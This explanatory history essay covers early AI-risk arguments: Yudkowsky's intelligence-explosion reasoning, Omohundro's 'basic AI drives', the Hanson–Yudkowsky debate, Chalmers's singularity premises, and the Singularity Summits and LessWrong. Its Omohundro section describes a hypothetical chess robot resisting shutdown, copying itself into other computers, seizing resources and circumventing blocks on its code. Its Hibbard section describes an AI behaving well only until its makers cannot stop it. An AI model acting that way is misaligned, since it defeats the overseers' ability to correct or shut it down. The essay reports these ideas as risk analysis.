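Yudkowsky (2006) drafted "Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk" for the 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. He wrote that he knew of no major works on the subject. He thought the greatest danger was that people would decide too early that they understood AI.

Yudkowsky thought people misjudge intelligence because they picture a scale that runs from a dull person to Einstein. On a scale that starts with an amoeba, that whole range is a small dot. An AI climbing the longer scale could therefore look stupid for years and then pass every human within a month or so. He doubted it would happen in just this way, because he did not expect a self-improving AI to climb at a steady pace.

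Yudkowsky took his main analogy from nuclear physics. In 1942 Enrico Fermi's team in Chicago stacked layers of graphite and uranium until the pile could sustain a chain reaction. Each layer added little, but the 57th took the pile past the point where each splitting atom triggered, on average, at least one more. Yudkowsky applied the same arithmetic to AI. If each improvement triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average, one improvement leads to about 1,700 in all and the process dies out. If each triggers 1.0006, the process has no natural end. By this reasoning, AI research could progress slowly for decades and still produce an AI whose abilities rose abruptly.

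The analogy with Fermi's nuclear pile shows that steady work can lead to a sudden result, but it doesn't show that AI has a critical threshold. Fermi could calculate beforehand which layer would make the pile critical, but nobody could do a similar calculation for AI.

Yudkowsky also argued that good behaviour during development is poor evidence of good goals. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had proposed training machines to recognize human happiness in faces and voices, then making that happiness the basic motive of more capable machines. Yudkowsky compared this to a story, which he warned might be apocryphal, about a neural network the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks. In the story, the network learned from 100 photographs and sorted another 100 perfectly, but failed when the Pentagon tried it. The researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so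 the network had learned to recognize the weather. Similarly, an AI trained to value smiles might behave well while helping people was the only way to get them, then make the tiny smiley faces Yudkowsky had warned about in 2004 once its makers could no longer stop it. Hibbard replied that the comparison does not hold for reinforcement learning in general.

As in 2001, Yudkowsky planned for a sudden jump because he thought this was the cautious assumption. It meant that someone had to solve Friendly AI before anyone built an AGI. *Why AI may not foom*, a later online post, argued that because the prospects for surviving a sudden jump look grim, people might do more good by assuming a slow rise, if one is possible, and preparing for that.

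### Omohundro's chess robot

An AI doesn't have to be hostile to be dangerous. Yudkowsky's chapter made this point in a line that people still quote: "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else". Omohundro worked out the reasoning in "The Basic AI Drives", which he presented at a conference on AGI in Memphis in March 2008. His example was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. In the transcript, *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009), he argues that unless its designers are very careful, such a robot, if powerful enough, will resist being switched off, break into other computers to copy itself, and steal resources.

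The argument applies to any system that picks the actions most likely to achieve its goal, however its makers built it. It goes in steps:

- **Self-improvement.** A better algorithm helps the robot win more games for the rest of its existence, so few actions are worth more to it. If programmers block its access to its own code, it will treat the block as one more problem to solve, perhaps by building a second machine without the restriction.
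- **Consistency.** An agent that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will travel in circles and waste its fuel. Economists have proved that an agent avoids such traps only if it acts as though it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. An AI examining its own design has a reason to remove its inconsistencies before anyone exploits them.
- **Keeping its goals.** A robot that came to prefer checkers would play less chess, so by its present standards the change is a loss. Omohundro noted a few exceptions. One, which he owed to Carl Shulman, is an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge and lets its rivals know, in order to deter them.
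- **Survival and resources.** A robot that is switched off plays no more chess. More energy, matter and computing power help with almost any goal, and the robot has no built-in concern for whoever owns them.

Bostrom later generalized the point as the instrumental convergence thesis. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives" because they appear unless designers counteract them, so he was not predicting that every AI would have them. The argument also applies only to a machine whose goal concerns the outside world, and that depends on how the goal is worded. In Omohundro's example, a robot whose goal is to raise the number in its internal record of games won can change the number without playing. The consistency theorem describes an ideal and doesn't establish how close a real system will come to it, since removing every inconsistency takes resources.

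### Hanson and Yudkowsky, November 2008

On 12 November 2008, Hanson opened the debate with Yudkowsky on Overcoming Bias, where both men wrote. MIRI later collected the posts as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is slang for an AI becoming vastly more capable in a very short time.

Hanson began with an imaginary company called UberTool. It has found a set of tools that help improve one another, and it plans to refine them in secret until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. He asked what would persuade an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance. By his count, at most three bursts of mutual improvement in human history had been strong enough to change the growth rate of the world economy.

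Hanson based his own forecast on those bursts. He estimated that the number of human hunters doubled roughly every 250,000 years, the farming economy every 1,000 years and the industrial economy every 15. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. So he also expected enormous and rapid change, and thought that machine intelligence, probably in the form of brain emulations, could bring it. But he disputed the idea that one project would take all the gains. He put the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful at under 1%, and thought Yudkowsky put it above 10%.

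Hanson argued that Douglas Engelbart's laboratory was the closest thing to a real UberTool. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. It was years ahead of everyone else and had the right plan, but it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubted that seeing modern software would have saved the team. He thought useful tools depend on thousands of small insights, which a large community of builders and users has to accumulate.

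Hanson admired Cyc, Douglas Lenat's project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, because he thought intelligence comes mostly from a great deal of content and much less from a clever design. A small team in a basement can't produce all that content. Trade also makes it harder for one group to pull far ahead of the rest. A firm that buys its parts from others shares its gains with them, and rivals copy whatever ideas leak out. Hanson thought leaks explained why farming and industry had spread to many groups, whereas the earliest form of life had apparently eliminated all its competitors.

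Yudkowsky agreed that all these factors mattered, but added one that he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools made his staff somewhat more productive, but the staff still had to think up the next tool with the brains they were born with. An AI that rewrites its own code improves its own ability to invent. He also expected single insights to matter a great deal, because one insight can make a whole range of problems easier to solve.

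Yudkowsky's precedent was the human brain, which is about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has about six times as much prefrontal cortex. Natural selection had worked on it at a more or less steady pace, but the effects were far from steady. He concluded that modest changes to a mind's design can enormously change what it can do. He also thought AI projects would share less than Engelbart had. Scientists with similar values may share an invention like the computer mouse, but an AI that had taken over the internet's badly defended computers would have every reason to keep other AIs out.

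Hanson was not sure he understood "recursivity", and could not see why AIs should have a greater cumulative advantage than teams of people with tools. This reflected a disagreement about evidence. Hanson trusted concepts that researchers had already tested on many cases, such as those economists use to explain innovation. A precedent would have impressed him, but he could recall no small team that had won sudden power through tools that improved one another. Yudkowsky thought that past growth rates are a poor guide once their cause changes, and every economy on record had depended on the same kind of human brain. He looked instead at what causes growth and at the fossil record, arguing that human evolution should look different if extra intelligence had brought smaller and smaller benefits.

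Hanson and Yudkowsky each leaned heavily on one example. Engelbart's failure is weak evidence about a self-improvement loop that includes the inventor's mind, because his loop did not include his own. The rise of humans is ambiguous evidence because language lets people pool discoveries across thousands of minds and many generations, so part of the human advantage may come from the kind of accumulation that Hanson described. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, a wiki entry by Dai and Crowley named after the exchange, records an in-person rematch at the trading firm Jane Street Capital in June 2011 and a further post from Hanson in 2014.

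### When self-improvement explodes and when it fizzles

A simple equation makes the disagreement more precise. Let *I* be an AI's ability, starting at 1, and suppose that it grows at the rate

*dI*/*dt* = 0.1 × *I*^*r*

where *t* is time in years. Whatever the value of *r*, ability at first grows by 10% a year. The exponent *r* is the return to self-improvement. It is high if a more capable AI is much better at finding improvements, and low if the remaining improvements get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

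| Return (*r*) | First doubling of ability | Second doubling | Third doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 15 years | 60 years | 240 years |
| 0.5 | 8.3 years | 11.7 years | 16.6 years |
| 1 | 6.9 years | 6.9 years | 6.9 years |
| 2 | 5 years | 2.5 years | 1.25 years |

Each doubling takes longer than the last when *r* is below 1, and less time when *r* is above 1. At *r* = −1, growth slows so much that the process has, for practical purposes, fizzled out. At *r* = 2, the formula reaches infinity in year 10, though physical limits would stop a real machine before then. All four cases look much alike in the first year or two, so it is hard to tell from early progress which one is under way.

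In these terms, Yudkowsky believed that *r* stays low while humans with unimproved brains design the AI and rises once the AI takes over the design work. Hanson doubted that any single project could keep *r* above 1 for long, because the project would need discoveries made elsewhere.

Yudkowsky's technical report "Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics" (2013) is about how to estimate such returns from history. *New report*, the post that announced it, outlines some of the evidence, including the 1999 chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet. If many minds work together that poorly, humanity's combined thinking is a weaker rival to one large AI than we would expect from its population. But voting on chess moves is a poor model of science, where people can divide up the work.

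The evolutionary record is harder to interpret than the 2008 debate implied. Selection for intelligence probably grew stronger as human ancestors evolved, so a faster rise in ability does not necessarily mean that each step became easier. The curve relating effort to gains in intelligence may also differ between evolution, human engineers and AIs. Yudkowsky left open how large the gains from a given effort would be.

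### Chalmers's argument, premise by premise

David Chalmers, a philosopher best known for his work on consciousness, spoke at the 2009 Singularity Summit and turned the talk into a paper, *The Singularity* (Chalmers, 2010), for the *Journal of Consciousness Studies*. He set out the argument for an intelligence explosion so that anyone who rejected its conclusion would have to say which premise was false. He used "AI" for a machine at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" for one more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++" for one as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

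1. There will be AI within centuries.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ within decades.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ within decades.
4. Therefore there will be AI++ within centuries, or not much longer.

Each line of Chalmers's argument carries the proviso "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their ability to create others, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to go ahead. The journal printed 26 commentaries in 2012. *The Singularity: A Reply* (Chalmers, 2012) responded to them and counted four commentators who thought a singularity likely, about eleven who leaned that way or were sympathetic, three mild sceptics and seven outright ones.

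Chalmers gave two reasons for the first premise. One was that the brain is a machine, so people will eventually be able to emulate it. The other was that blind evolution produced human intelligence, so engineers with foresight should manage it faster. Shulman and Bostrom pointed out that the second reason overlooks the selection effect that also distorts the record of past disasters. However rarely intelligence evolves, anyone who looks back will find that it evolved in their own past. Chalmers partly conceded the point, giving the evolutionary argument a secondary role and relying mainly on emulation.

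That makes the second premise harder to defend. It holds if people build the first AI by an "extendible" method, one they can easily improve to produce more intelligent systems. Programs and learning algorithms usually qualify. Brain emulation does not, as Chalmers acknowledged, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. He answered that emulated researchers on fast hardware would soon find an extendible method. This is plausible, but it means that his best-supported route to human-level AI needs a further discovery to go beyond that level.

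The third premise is Good's argument in a stricter form. Suppose the first AI+ exceeds its creator by an amount δ. If every AI in the series can build a successor that exceeds it by at least δ, enough steps lead to AI++. This assumes what Chalmers called the "proportionality thesis", that an increase in intelligence brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. He also described how it could fail. If the first generation gains 10%, the next 5%, the next 2.5% and so on, the series never gets more than about 21% above its starting point. With a steady 10% gain, the fiftieth generation would be more than 100 times as intelligent as the original.

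The computer scientist Drew McDermott pressed this objection, arguing that a series of shrinking gains runs into a limit and that no method extends forever. Chalmers replied that his definition of δ rules out shrinking gains, and that smarter systems would find new methods when the old ones ran out. The first reply is formally correct but doesn't settle the dispute, which is about whether real AIs would satisfy the definition. Chalmers admitted that the issue was difficult and was disappointed that no commentator had examined the proportionality thesis itself. He also argued that even if algorithms hit a limit, a machine that could do in one second what the hundreds of geniuses of the Manhattan Project did in five years would be far beyond people through speed alone.

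Hanson objected that the conclusion was too weak to matter, since rising IQ scores and cultural development would get humanity to AI++ anyway. Chalmers replied that at three IQ points a decade, 300 years would add 90 points, far less than the gap between a mouse and a human.

A teacher in one of Chalmers's audiences raised a more awkward comparison, pointing out that if better teachers can train better teachers, Good's reasoning seems to predict a "teaching explosion", which nobody has seen. Chalmers suggested that a teacher who is 10% better may not produce pupils who are 10% better at teaching, and that the brain limits how far the process can go. A designer of AIs does not face the brain's limit, but the doubt about proportional gains applies to machines as well. Thorstad (2022) later argued in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that the hypothesis needs scientifically implausible assumptions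 about growth, and that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom had justified them.

### AI in AI research by 2026

By November 2026, AI was doing part of this work itself. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, judged that it already speeds up the building of new models considerably, although people still handle some of the steps. As a test, Conitzer asked an AI system, in a single prompt with no technical guidance, to train a language model from scratch. The system did so and then improved the model somewhat, though the model remained far weaker than the system itself. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* defines recursive self-improvement broadly enough to include cases where humans do almost all the work and cases where the gains quickly fizzle. By that definition, the loop that Yudkowsky described has started. It is under way at several competing companies,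 as Hanson would have expected, and it depends heavily on computing power that an ordinary user doesn't have. Conitzer also thought that a few key improvements to the algorithms might be enough for an AI to train a model more powerful than itself, which is closer to Yudkowsky's view of insight. The test does not measure the return to self-improvement, and Conitzer thought the process could either fizzle out or really take off.

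## The Singularity Summits and press coverage, 2006 to 2012

Chalmers first presented his argument at the Singularity Summit, a public conference held every year from 2006 to 2012. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, an archive of the talks, lists the Singularity Institute, Ray Kurzweil and Peter Thiel as the conference's founders. Thiel, the PayPal co-founder, was also one of the institute's main donors. The Summits introduced the institute to scientists, supporters and reporters. They also linked the institute's warning about AI to Kurzweil's hopeful forecast, and many people confused the two.

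### From a free day at Stanford to a $585 ticket

The first Summit took place in Stanford University's Memorial Auditorium on 13 May 2006. The press release, which Yudkowsky (2006) forwarded to the Extropians list in *Singularity Summit at Stanford, 5/13*, names Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program as the host and the institute as one of six co-sponsors, along with Thiel's hedge fund and Kurzweil's website. Tyler Emerson, the institute's executive director, also played down the institute's role, calling the Summit "a Stanford event" in an update to Fight Aging!'s *The Singularity Summit at Stanford, May 13th*. He added that Thiel had become involved partly because Yudkowsky's work impressed him, so Thiel's interest in that work predated the conference.

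Admission was free, and michaelroyames (2006), in *Singularity Summit at Stanford*, an online events listing, put the number of seats at around 1,800. From 2009 the Summit alternated between New York and the San Francisco Bay Area. The dates below come from Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*:

| Date | Place | Some of the speakers |
|---|---|---|
| 13 May 2006 | Stanford | Nick Bostrom, Douglas Hofstadter, Sebastian Thrun |
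| 8–9 September 2007 | San Francisco | Rodney Brooks, Peter Norvig, Steve Omohundro |
| 25 October 2008 | San Jose | Vernor Vinge, John Horgan, Intel's Justin Rattner |
| 3–4 October 2009 | New York | David Chalmers, Marcus Hutter, Stephen Wolfram |
| 14–15 August 2010 | San Francisco | Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg, the magician James Randi |
| 15–16 October 2011 | New York | Max Tegmark, Jaan Tallinn, Christof Koch |
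| 13–14 October 2012 | San Francisco | Daniel Kahneman, Steven Pinker, Peter Norvig |

The attendance figures come from the institute. According to MIRI's archive, the event regularly attracted over 800 people. In December 2012 the institute put the figure at about 1,000, in a description that the Swiss AI laboratory IDSIA circulated before a visit by institute staff.

By 2011 a Summit ticket cost $585, or $485 with a discount advertised on LessWrong. One reader said that even the lower price would put off family members, and pointed out that a similar science conference charged $65. The institute replied that it had more prominent speakers and little corporate sponsorship.

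### What the talks were about

The 2006 press release lists a question for each of nine speakers, and most of the questions concern danger or control. Bostrom's question was whether superintelligence would help reduce existential risks such as nanotechnological warfare, and Yudkowsky's was how to shape the intelligence explosion for humanity's benefit. Even Kurzweil's was partly about how humans would stay in control. The environmental writer Bill McKibben, whose talk was called "Being good enough", took part from Maine as a life-size 3D image.

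The emphasis changed over the following years. MIRI's archive lists 19 individual talks for 2007 and 23 for 2011, leaving out introductions, panels and debates. Their titles suggest this division:

| Subject | 2007 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| AI risk or machine ethics | 4 | 1 |
| Other AI and robotics | 7 | 7 |
| Life extension and medicine | 0 | 3 |
| Everything else | 8 | 12 |

AI risk therefore fell from 21% of the talks in 2007 to 4% in 2011. The four talks on it in 2007 were by Yudkowsky on Friendly AI, Omohundro on self-improving AI, J. Storrs Hall on revising Asimov's laws of robotics, and Charles Harper on superintelligence and the "dilemma of power". In 2011 only Yudkowsky's "Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence" was clearly about AI risk. Other speakers that year discussed the history of Bayes' theorem, regenerative medicine, a Russian project called "Immortality 2045"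 and IBM's quiz-playing computer, Watson. Titles are a rough guide, and Tallinn and Tegmark may have covered existential risk in talks with broader titles. Counting both would raise the 2011 share to 13%.

The programmes did not drift steadily towards life extension. In 2009, the institute's Anna Salamon gave two talks, one of them on shaping the intelligence explosion, and Yudkowsky spoke on "cognitive biases and giant risks". The 2010 programme had talks on using AI against ageing, a mouse that regenerates tissue, and the boundary between life and death, while Yudkowsky spoke on "Simplified humanism and positive futurism". *The Singularity Wars* (JoshuaFox, 2013), a LessWrong post by a MIRI research associate, called the Summit "always off-topic" for the institute. That description fits the 2011 Summit well but is unfair to the 2006 one.

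### What the institute wanted from it

The Singularity Institute used the Summit to find people. In its *December 2012 Newsletter* (2012), executive director Luke Muehlhauser described the conference as part of 12 years of "movement-building" that had produced a community of supporters and a pool of potential researchers. Fox said more bluntly that the institute was collecting "geek heroes" whose presence on stage would suggest that it was serious, even if they didn't share its views.

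Several of the speakers were leading figures in AI. Thrun directed Stanford's AI laboratory and had led the team that won a $2 million race for driverless vehicles. Brooks was a roboticist at MIT. Norvig worked at Google and had written the standard AI textbook with Stuart Russell. None of their talks was obviously about the institute's problem. Thrun spoke on self-driving cars and Norvig on the history of technological change. Brooks's title, "The Singularity: A Period Not An Event", suggests that he disagreed with the idea of a sudden explosion.

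The contacts may still have mattered. The third edition of Russell and Norvig's textbook, published in December 2009, was the first to mention Friendly AI and Yudkowsky, according to Timelines Wiki. Norvig and Yudkowsky had been on the same Summit programme two years earlier, though that doesn't prove the conference led to the mention. The evidence is better for three other speakers. MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013) credits Michael Vassar, the institute's president during the later Summits, with building relationships with Chalmers, Tegmark and the psychologist Gary Marcus. Chalmers then wrote his two papers on the singularity, Marcus wrote about AI safety for the general press, and Tegmark was preparing a book with a section on the subject.

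Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, announced in its *Singularity Summit* (2010) that he would attend the conference. He thought the risks of AI deserved serious discussion and regretted that many people laughed them off, but he did not think donating to the institute was a strong way to do good.

### Mistaken for Kurzweil

Kurzweil appeared at all seven Summits, and MIRI's archive lists Yudkowsky at five. In the 2006 press release, Kurzweil predicted that by the 2040s "our civilization will be billions of times more intelligent", which sounds like a promise. Yudkowsky thought the outcome would be bad unless someone first solved a hard technical problem. People who came to hear Kurzweil's prediction could easily miss this warning.

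The two organizations' similar names made this worse. In 2008 Kurzweil co-founded Singularity University, a California organization that taught executives and students about fast-moving technologies. One of the institute's supporters complained that academics couldn't tell the two apart and regarded the university's $25,000 two-month course as some sort of scam. An institute employee said that almost every reporter also confused the two.

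Fox wrote that Kurzweil had served on the institute's board in the years up to 2010. Muehlhauser replied in the comments that, as far as he could tell from the minutes, for most of that time Kurzweil had not known he was on the board. In *Suggest alternate names for the "Singularity Institute"*, the institute wondered whether the word "singularity" was keeping it away from "many of the people we care most about reaching".

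### What reporters wrote

The first headlines were close to the institute's own subject. On 12 May 2006, the day before the Stanford event, the *San Francisco Chronicle* ran an article headlined "Smarter than thou?" that described a conference about machines more powerful than their creators. The Associated Press headlined its 9 September 2007 story on the second Summit "What will happen when machines outthink us?"

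The biggest story focused on immortality rather than AI risk. In February 2011, *Time* put the Singularity on its cover with the line "2045: The Year Man Becomes Immortal". (MIRI's archive dates the article to 2010.) The 2045 date and the emphasis on immortality both came from Kurzweil. The institute gained a cover story in a national magazine, but the cover did not mention concerns about AI.

Reporters who attended the summits often wrote about the crowd. The New Atlantis, a journal critical of transhumanism, described a 2009 panel on which Vassar asked Thiel, Yudkowsky and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey when they had first wanted to change the world. Yudkowsky answered that once he saw there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world". The writer found Yudkowsky condescending, thought he made the audience uncomfortable, and found Thiel the most charming, but wrote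 almost nothing about whether the panellists were right.

Carl Zimmer, a science writer who said he had "a strong immune defense against hype", went to hear the Singularity Summit talks for Scientific American. He mingled with people wearing "S" lapel pins and was tempted to reject everything they told him. He was on the Summit's programme in 2012.

### The *IEEE Spectrum* issue and its sceptics

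The engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* published a special report on the Singularity in June 2008. *Slipping towards the Singularity* (2008), a post on the discussion site MetaFilter, mentions articles by Robin Hanson on the economics of the Singularity and by Vinge on how to recognize its approach. In *IEEE Special Report On the Singularity* (2008), a post on Slashdot, jbcarr83 thought most of the contributors expected a singularity, but was more impressed by the physicist Richard Jones's objections to Eric Drexler's nanomachines.

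The sceptics focused on immortality and the brain. In IEEE Spectrum's *Waiting for the Rapture*, Glenn Zorpette wrote that believers in the Singularity, like many people before them, yearned to escape death, and he mocked their hope of moving their minds into computers. In *The Consciousness Conundrum* (2008), the science journalist John Horgan argued that enthusiasts underestimated the brain's complexity. He cited the Nobel laureate Gerald Edelman, who held that every brain is unique and constantly changes with experience. Horgan concluded that the Singularity is "a religious rather than a scientific vision" and a distraction from problems such as poverty, climate change and nuclear proliferation.

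The neuroscientists Koch and Tononi (2008) were less dismissive. They expected people to create consciousness artificially one day, though perhaps not in the way popular scenarios described.

Horgan's argument is a good reply to anyone who expects to copy a human mind by a particular date. It matters much less to Yudkowsky's case, because he did not expect the first powerful AI to be a copy of a brain. Omohundro's chess robot also does not need to be conscious to resist being switched off. Zorpette described an intelligence explosion, in a passage that Ross (2008) reproduced in *IEEE Special Report The Singularity*, but his objection was to the hope of living forever.

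The institute let its critics speak at the San Jose Summit in October 2008, four months after the issue came out. Zorpette and Horgan debated Kurzweil there about the Singularity.

### Horgan's two interviews with Yudkowsky

Horgan also interviewed Yudkowsky in 2008 for Bloggingheads.tv, a website of filmed conversations. He later admitted that the interview went badly because he had assumed Yudkowsky was "a disciple of Singularity guru Ray Kurzweil". In a 2009 essay called "Science Cult", Horgan warned against "an apocalyptic cult masquerading as science".

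Horgan tried again in 2016 with written questions, published as *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*. He asked how Yudkowsky's view differed from Kurzweil's, and Yudkowsky gave a long list. Yudkowsky considered AI a software problem, so hardware trends could not show when it would arrive. He did not expect people to merge with machines or things to turn out well by default. He had stopped using the word "Singularity" because it had acquired too many incompatible meanings.

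Horgan then asked why he was wrong to call the idea an "escapist, pseudoscientific" fantasy. Yudkowsky replied that Horgan was trying to "forecast empirical facts by psychoanalyzing people". Some people will be escapist whether or not an AI can improve itself without limit, so their escapism is little evidence either way. He argued that a person who wants to know whether there are goblins in the closet should look, however childish the belief. He suggested chess programs as a test, because they should have become much harder to improve after passing the best players if human ability were a natural ceiling, and they had not.

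This answers the charge of escapism but not all of Horgan's complaint. Chess is a narrow skill, and progress beyond human level there doesn't show that an AI could keep improving its own design. Horgan had also asked what would be lost by attending to AI instead of present suffering. Yudkowsky accepted that if he was wrong, the money spent on his institute could have bought mosquito nets, but he argued that if he was right, the children saved by the nets would die anyway. He thought the second case far more probable, but he and Horgan disagreed on that very point.

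### The sale to Singularity University

On 6 December 2012, Singularity University (2012) announced that it had bought the Summit, along with the Singularity Institute's brand and the web address singularity.org. It planned a larger conference on the subjects it taught, including energy, medicine, nanotechnology and entrepreneurship. The institute would help produce the event in some later years. The deal also required the institute to change its name, which MIRI (2013) explained as a way to avoid confusion between the two organizations.

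Muehlhauser gave two reasons for selling: the word "Singularity" had broadened in meaning since 2000, and the institute wanted to spend more of its money on research. In its December newsletter, the institute declared "Mission Accomplished Well Enough to Pivot to Research" and said that most of the proceeds would go into a separate fund for a Friendly AI team. Neither side gave the price in its announcement.

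The timing of the sale had other causes besides the wish to do research. According to MIRI's January newsletter, Singularity University made the first approach in late 2011, a year before the deal closed. The newsletter compared the sale to a "successful exit", investors' term for selling a start-up at a profit. The people who had built the conference were also leaving. Vassar had already joined another company, and Amy Willey, who organized the last three Summits, had moved to Michigan.

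Supporters mostly approved. Fox was pleased that the two organizations had resolved the overlap in their names with a payment rather than a quarrel. A commenter called Larks was "delighted", found it bizarre that the institute had given stage time to people who disagreed with it, and expected to donate more as a result. Another, Mitchell_Porter, asked whether the institute would replace the Summit with meetings on the separate problems of Friendly AI.

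Objections to the sale are harder to find. One LessWrong reader doubted that giving up the name was worth whatever Singularity University had paid. Timelines Wiki reports a more serious worry, that the new owner's broader programme would dilute the Summit's focus on the long term, though the institute had already diluted that focus itself by 2011. Neither of the wiki's two cited sources, the university's press release and Fox's post, raises this worry.

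## Overcoming Bias, LessWrong and rationality training

The Summits could draw a large audience for a weekend, but Yudkowsky thought most people who heard his argument about AI lacked the habits of thought needed to judge it. From 2006 to 2009 he wrote hundreds of essays on how to reason, many of which never mention AI. The rationalist community formed around these essays, and the Singularity Institute found staff and donors in it.

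He had considered something similar in April 2003, when, according to Timelines Wiki, he told the SL4 list that the institute needed bright programmers and that he planned a book on rationality to attract talent. In "Rationality: Common Interest of Many Causes", he recalled that after "years of bogging down" he had turned to creating rationalists. He expected many of them to prefer other causes, but accepted this because those causes would also teach people to reason, and some of those people might help his own.

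In a 2011 interview he said that people had to learn the basics before they could follow the advanced arguments. Without those basics, he added, saving the world through AI research could not compete for support with a "Society for Treating Rare Diseases in Cute Kittens".

### Why reasoning came first

Yudkowsky (2008) gave the fullest version of the case in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, one of his two chapters in the book *Global Catastrophic Risks*. His August 2006 draft shows that he had worked out the case before he began blogging.

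Yudkowsky's chapter applies decades of psychology experiments to disasters that leave no chance to learn by trial and error. People judge a danger by what they have lived through. Residents of flood plains turn down flood insurance even at heavily subsidized prices, and treat the worst flood they remember as the worst that can happen. Dams make floods less frequent, but people then take fewer precautions, and the average yearly damage goes up. Nobody has lived through human extinction, so Yudkowsky expected people to underestimate it.

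Detail also distorts judgement. In one study, business students about to fly to Bangkok were willing to pay an average of $17.19 for terrorism insurance on the flight home, $13.90 for both flights and $7.44 for the whole trip, although the last covered the most. A specific story feels more likely than a vague one that includes it. For the same reason, people overestimate the chance that every event in a series will happen and underestimate the chance that at least one will. If seven independent dangers each have a 10% chance of occurring, the chance that at least one occurs is 1 − 0.9⁷, or about 52%. Extinction is this kind of risk, because any one of many causes would be enough.

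Yudkowsky added that people "do not become any smarter" when survival is at stake. They make these mistakes because they don't know how to do better, and experimenters who offered large rewards for good answers often found the same errors. People are also less likely to respond to danger when others around them stay calm. In one experiment, smoke came under the door of a room, and 75% of people sitting alone reported it. Only 10% did when two others in the room, who were working for the experimenters, ignored the smoke.

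He concluded that anyone studying such a risk needs both technical knowledge and training in these errors, because an expert on bias who can't read the equations can't check a physicist's work. Few people had both, so the institute would have to train some.

The evidence supports this argument only in part. The same research shows that people overestimate rare and dramatic causes of death, so they might also overestimate the danger of an AI taking over the world. The list of biases therefore doesn't establish whether people worry about AI too little or too much. Yudkowsky conceded that nobody had yet run experiments on how people think about extinction. He also gave himself as an example of the opposite error, because he had once put a 90% chance on someone developing AI between 2005 and 2025, with 2018 the most likely year. He now called this "complete gibberish".

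### Overcoming Bias

The blog Overcoming Bias opened on 20 November 2006 with a post by Robin Hanson on how to join, which is listed in the LessWrong Wiki's *Overcoming Bias*. Three days later, *Transhumanist philosophers want to help you overcome your biases* (2006), a post on another blog, named Bostrom, Yudkowsky, Hal Finney and Peter McCluskey as Hanson's fellow founders and described the site as part of the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI). Sandberg counts the blog among FHI's outreach. Hanson became an FHI research associate at about the same time. He says that tenure at George Mason University, which he won in 2005, gave him the freedom to blog.

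According to Overcoming Bias' *About* page, a few dozen people wrote for the site, but Hanson and Yudkowsky wrote most of the posts, and none of the organizations that supported it paid them to blog. Would-be contributors first had to send Hanson a thoughtful essay. The site's stated subject was how to bring beliefs closer to reality when people are prone to wishful thinking and overconfidence, and to believing they have already corrected for both.

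Econlib (2007), an economics site, summarized Hanson's own argument for putting this subject ahead of every other cause. He argued that people who disagree with you are usually more right than you think, so you may be wrong about the cause you support and should try to reduce the chance of error before devoting yourself to it. The Econlib writer didn't accept this, and neither did the economist Tyler Cowen. One difficulty is that the argument sets no stopping point. A person can always become a little less biased, so a donor who waited for certainty would never give. One commenter could not find a definition of "bias" on the blog, and another was already complaining that it had become an echo chamber.

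In late 2008 the blog also hosted Hanson and Yudkowsky's debate on the speed of an intelligence explosion.

### What the Sequences taught

Yudkowsky arranged his posts in series to be read in order, so readers called them the Sequences. They cover probability, the misuse of words, evolution, quantum physics and ethics. LessWrong Wiki's *Article summaries* condenses the first post, "The Martial Art of Rationality", to the claim that rationality is a technique to be trained.

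In a 2007 essay, Yudkowsky argued that if seeing something would strengthen a belief, not seeing it has to weaken that belief. His example was Earl Warren, who as attorney general of California argued in 1942 that Japanese Americans were a threat. When someone objected that they had committed no sabotage, Warren replied that this was the most ominous sign of all, because it suggested they were saving themselves for a coordinated attack.

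Suppose an official starts out 20% confident that a secret network of saboteurs exists. Of 1,000 possible worlds, 200 contain a network and 800 do not. Suppose also that a network would already have struck in 40% of the worlds that contain one, and that lone saboteurs would have struck in 5% of the others:

| What has happened so far | Worlds with a network | Worlds without one | Chance that a network exists |
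|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage | 80 | 40 | 66.7% |
| No sabotage | 120 | 760 | 13.6% |

A network might be holding back, as Warren feared, but an absence of sabotage is still more likely if there is no network. The official's confidence should therefore fall from 20% to 13.6%. Beforehand, the official should have expected a 12% chance of sabotage and an 88% chance of none. Weighted by those chances, the two possible confidence levels average 66.7% × 0.12 + 13.6% × 0.88 = 20%, the starting figure. Because the likely small fall balances the unlikely large rise, someone who expects to end up more confident whatever happens has made a mistake.

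The rule also applies to people who worry about AI. Yudkowsky had argued that an AI might look stupid for years and then surpass every human within a month. Anyone who concludes from this that a clumsy program is no reason to worry less can't treat an impressive one as a reason to worry more.

Yudkowsky thought lessons like this could do harm. In *Knowing About Biases Can Hurt People*, he cited experiments in which politically knowledgeable people were more prone to some biases because they had more ammunition against unwelcome facts. Someone who learns that experts are overconfident can use this against any expert they dislike. He repeated the warning in his 2008 chapter, where he asked readers to find the factual errors in an argument before diagnosing the person who made it.

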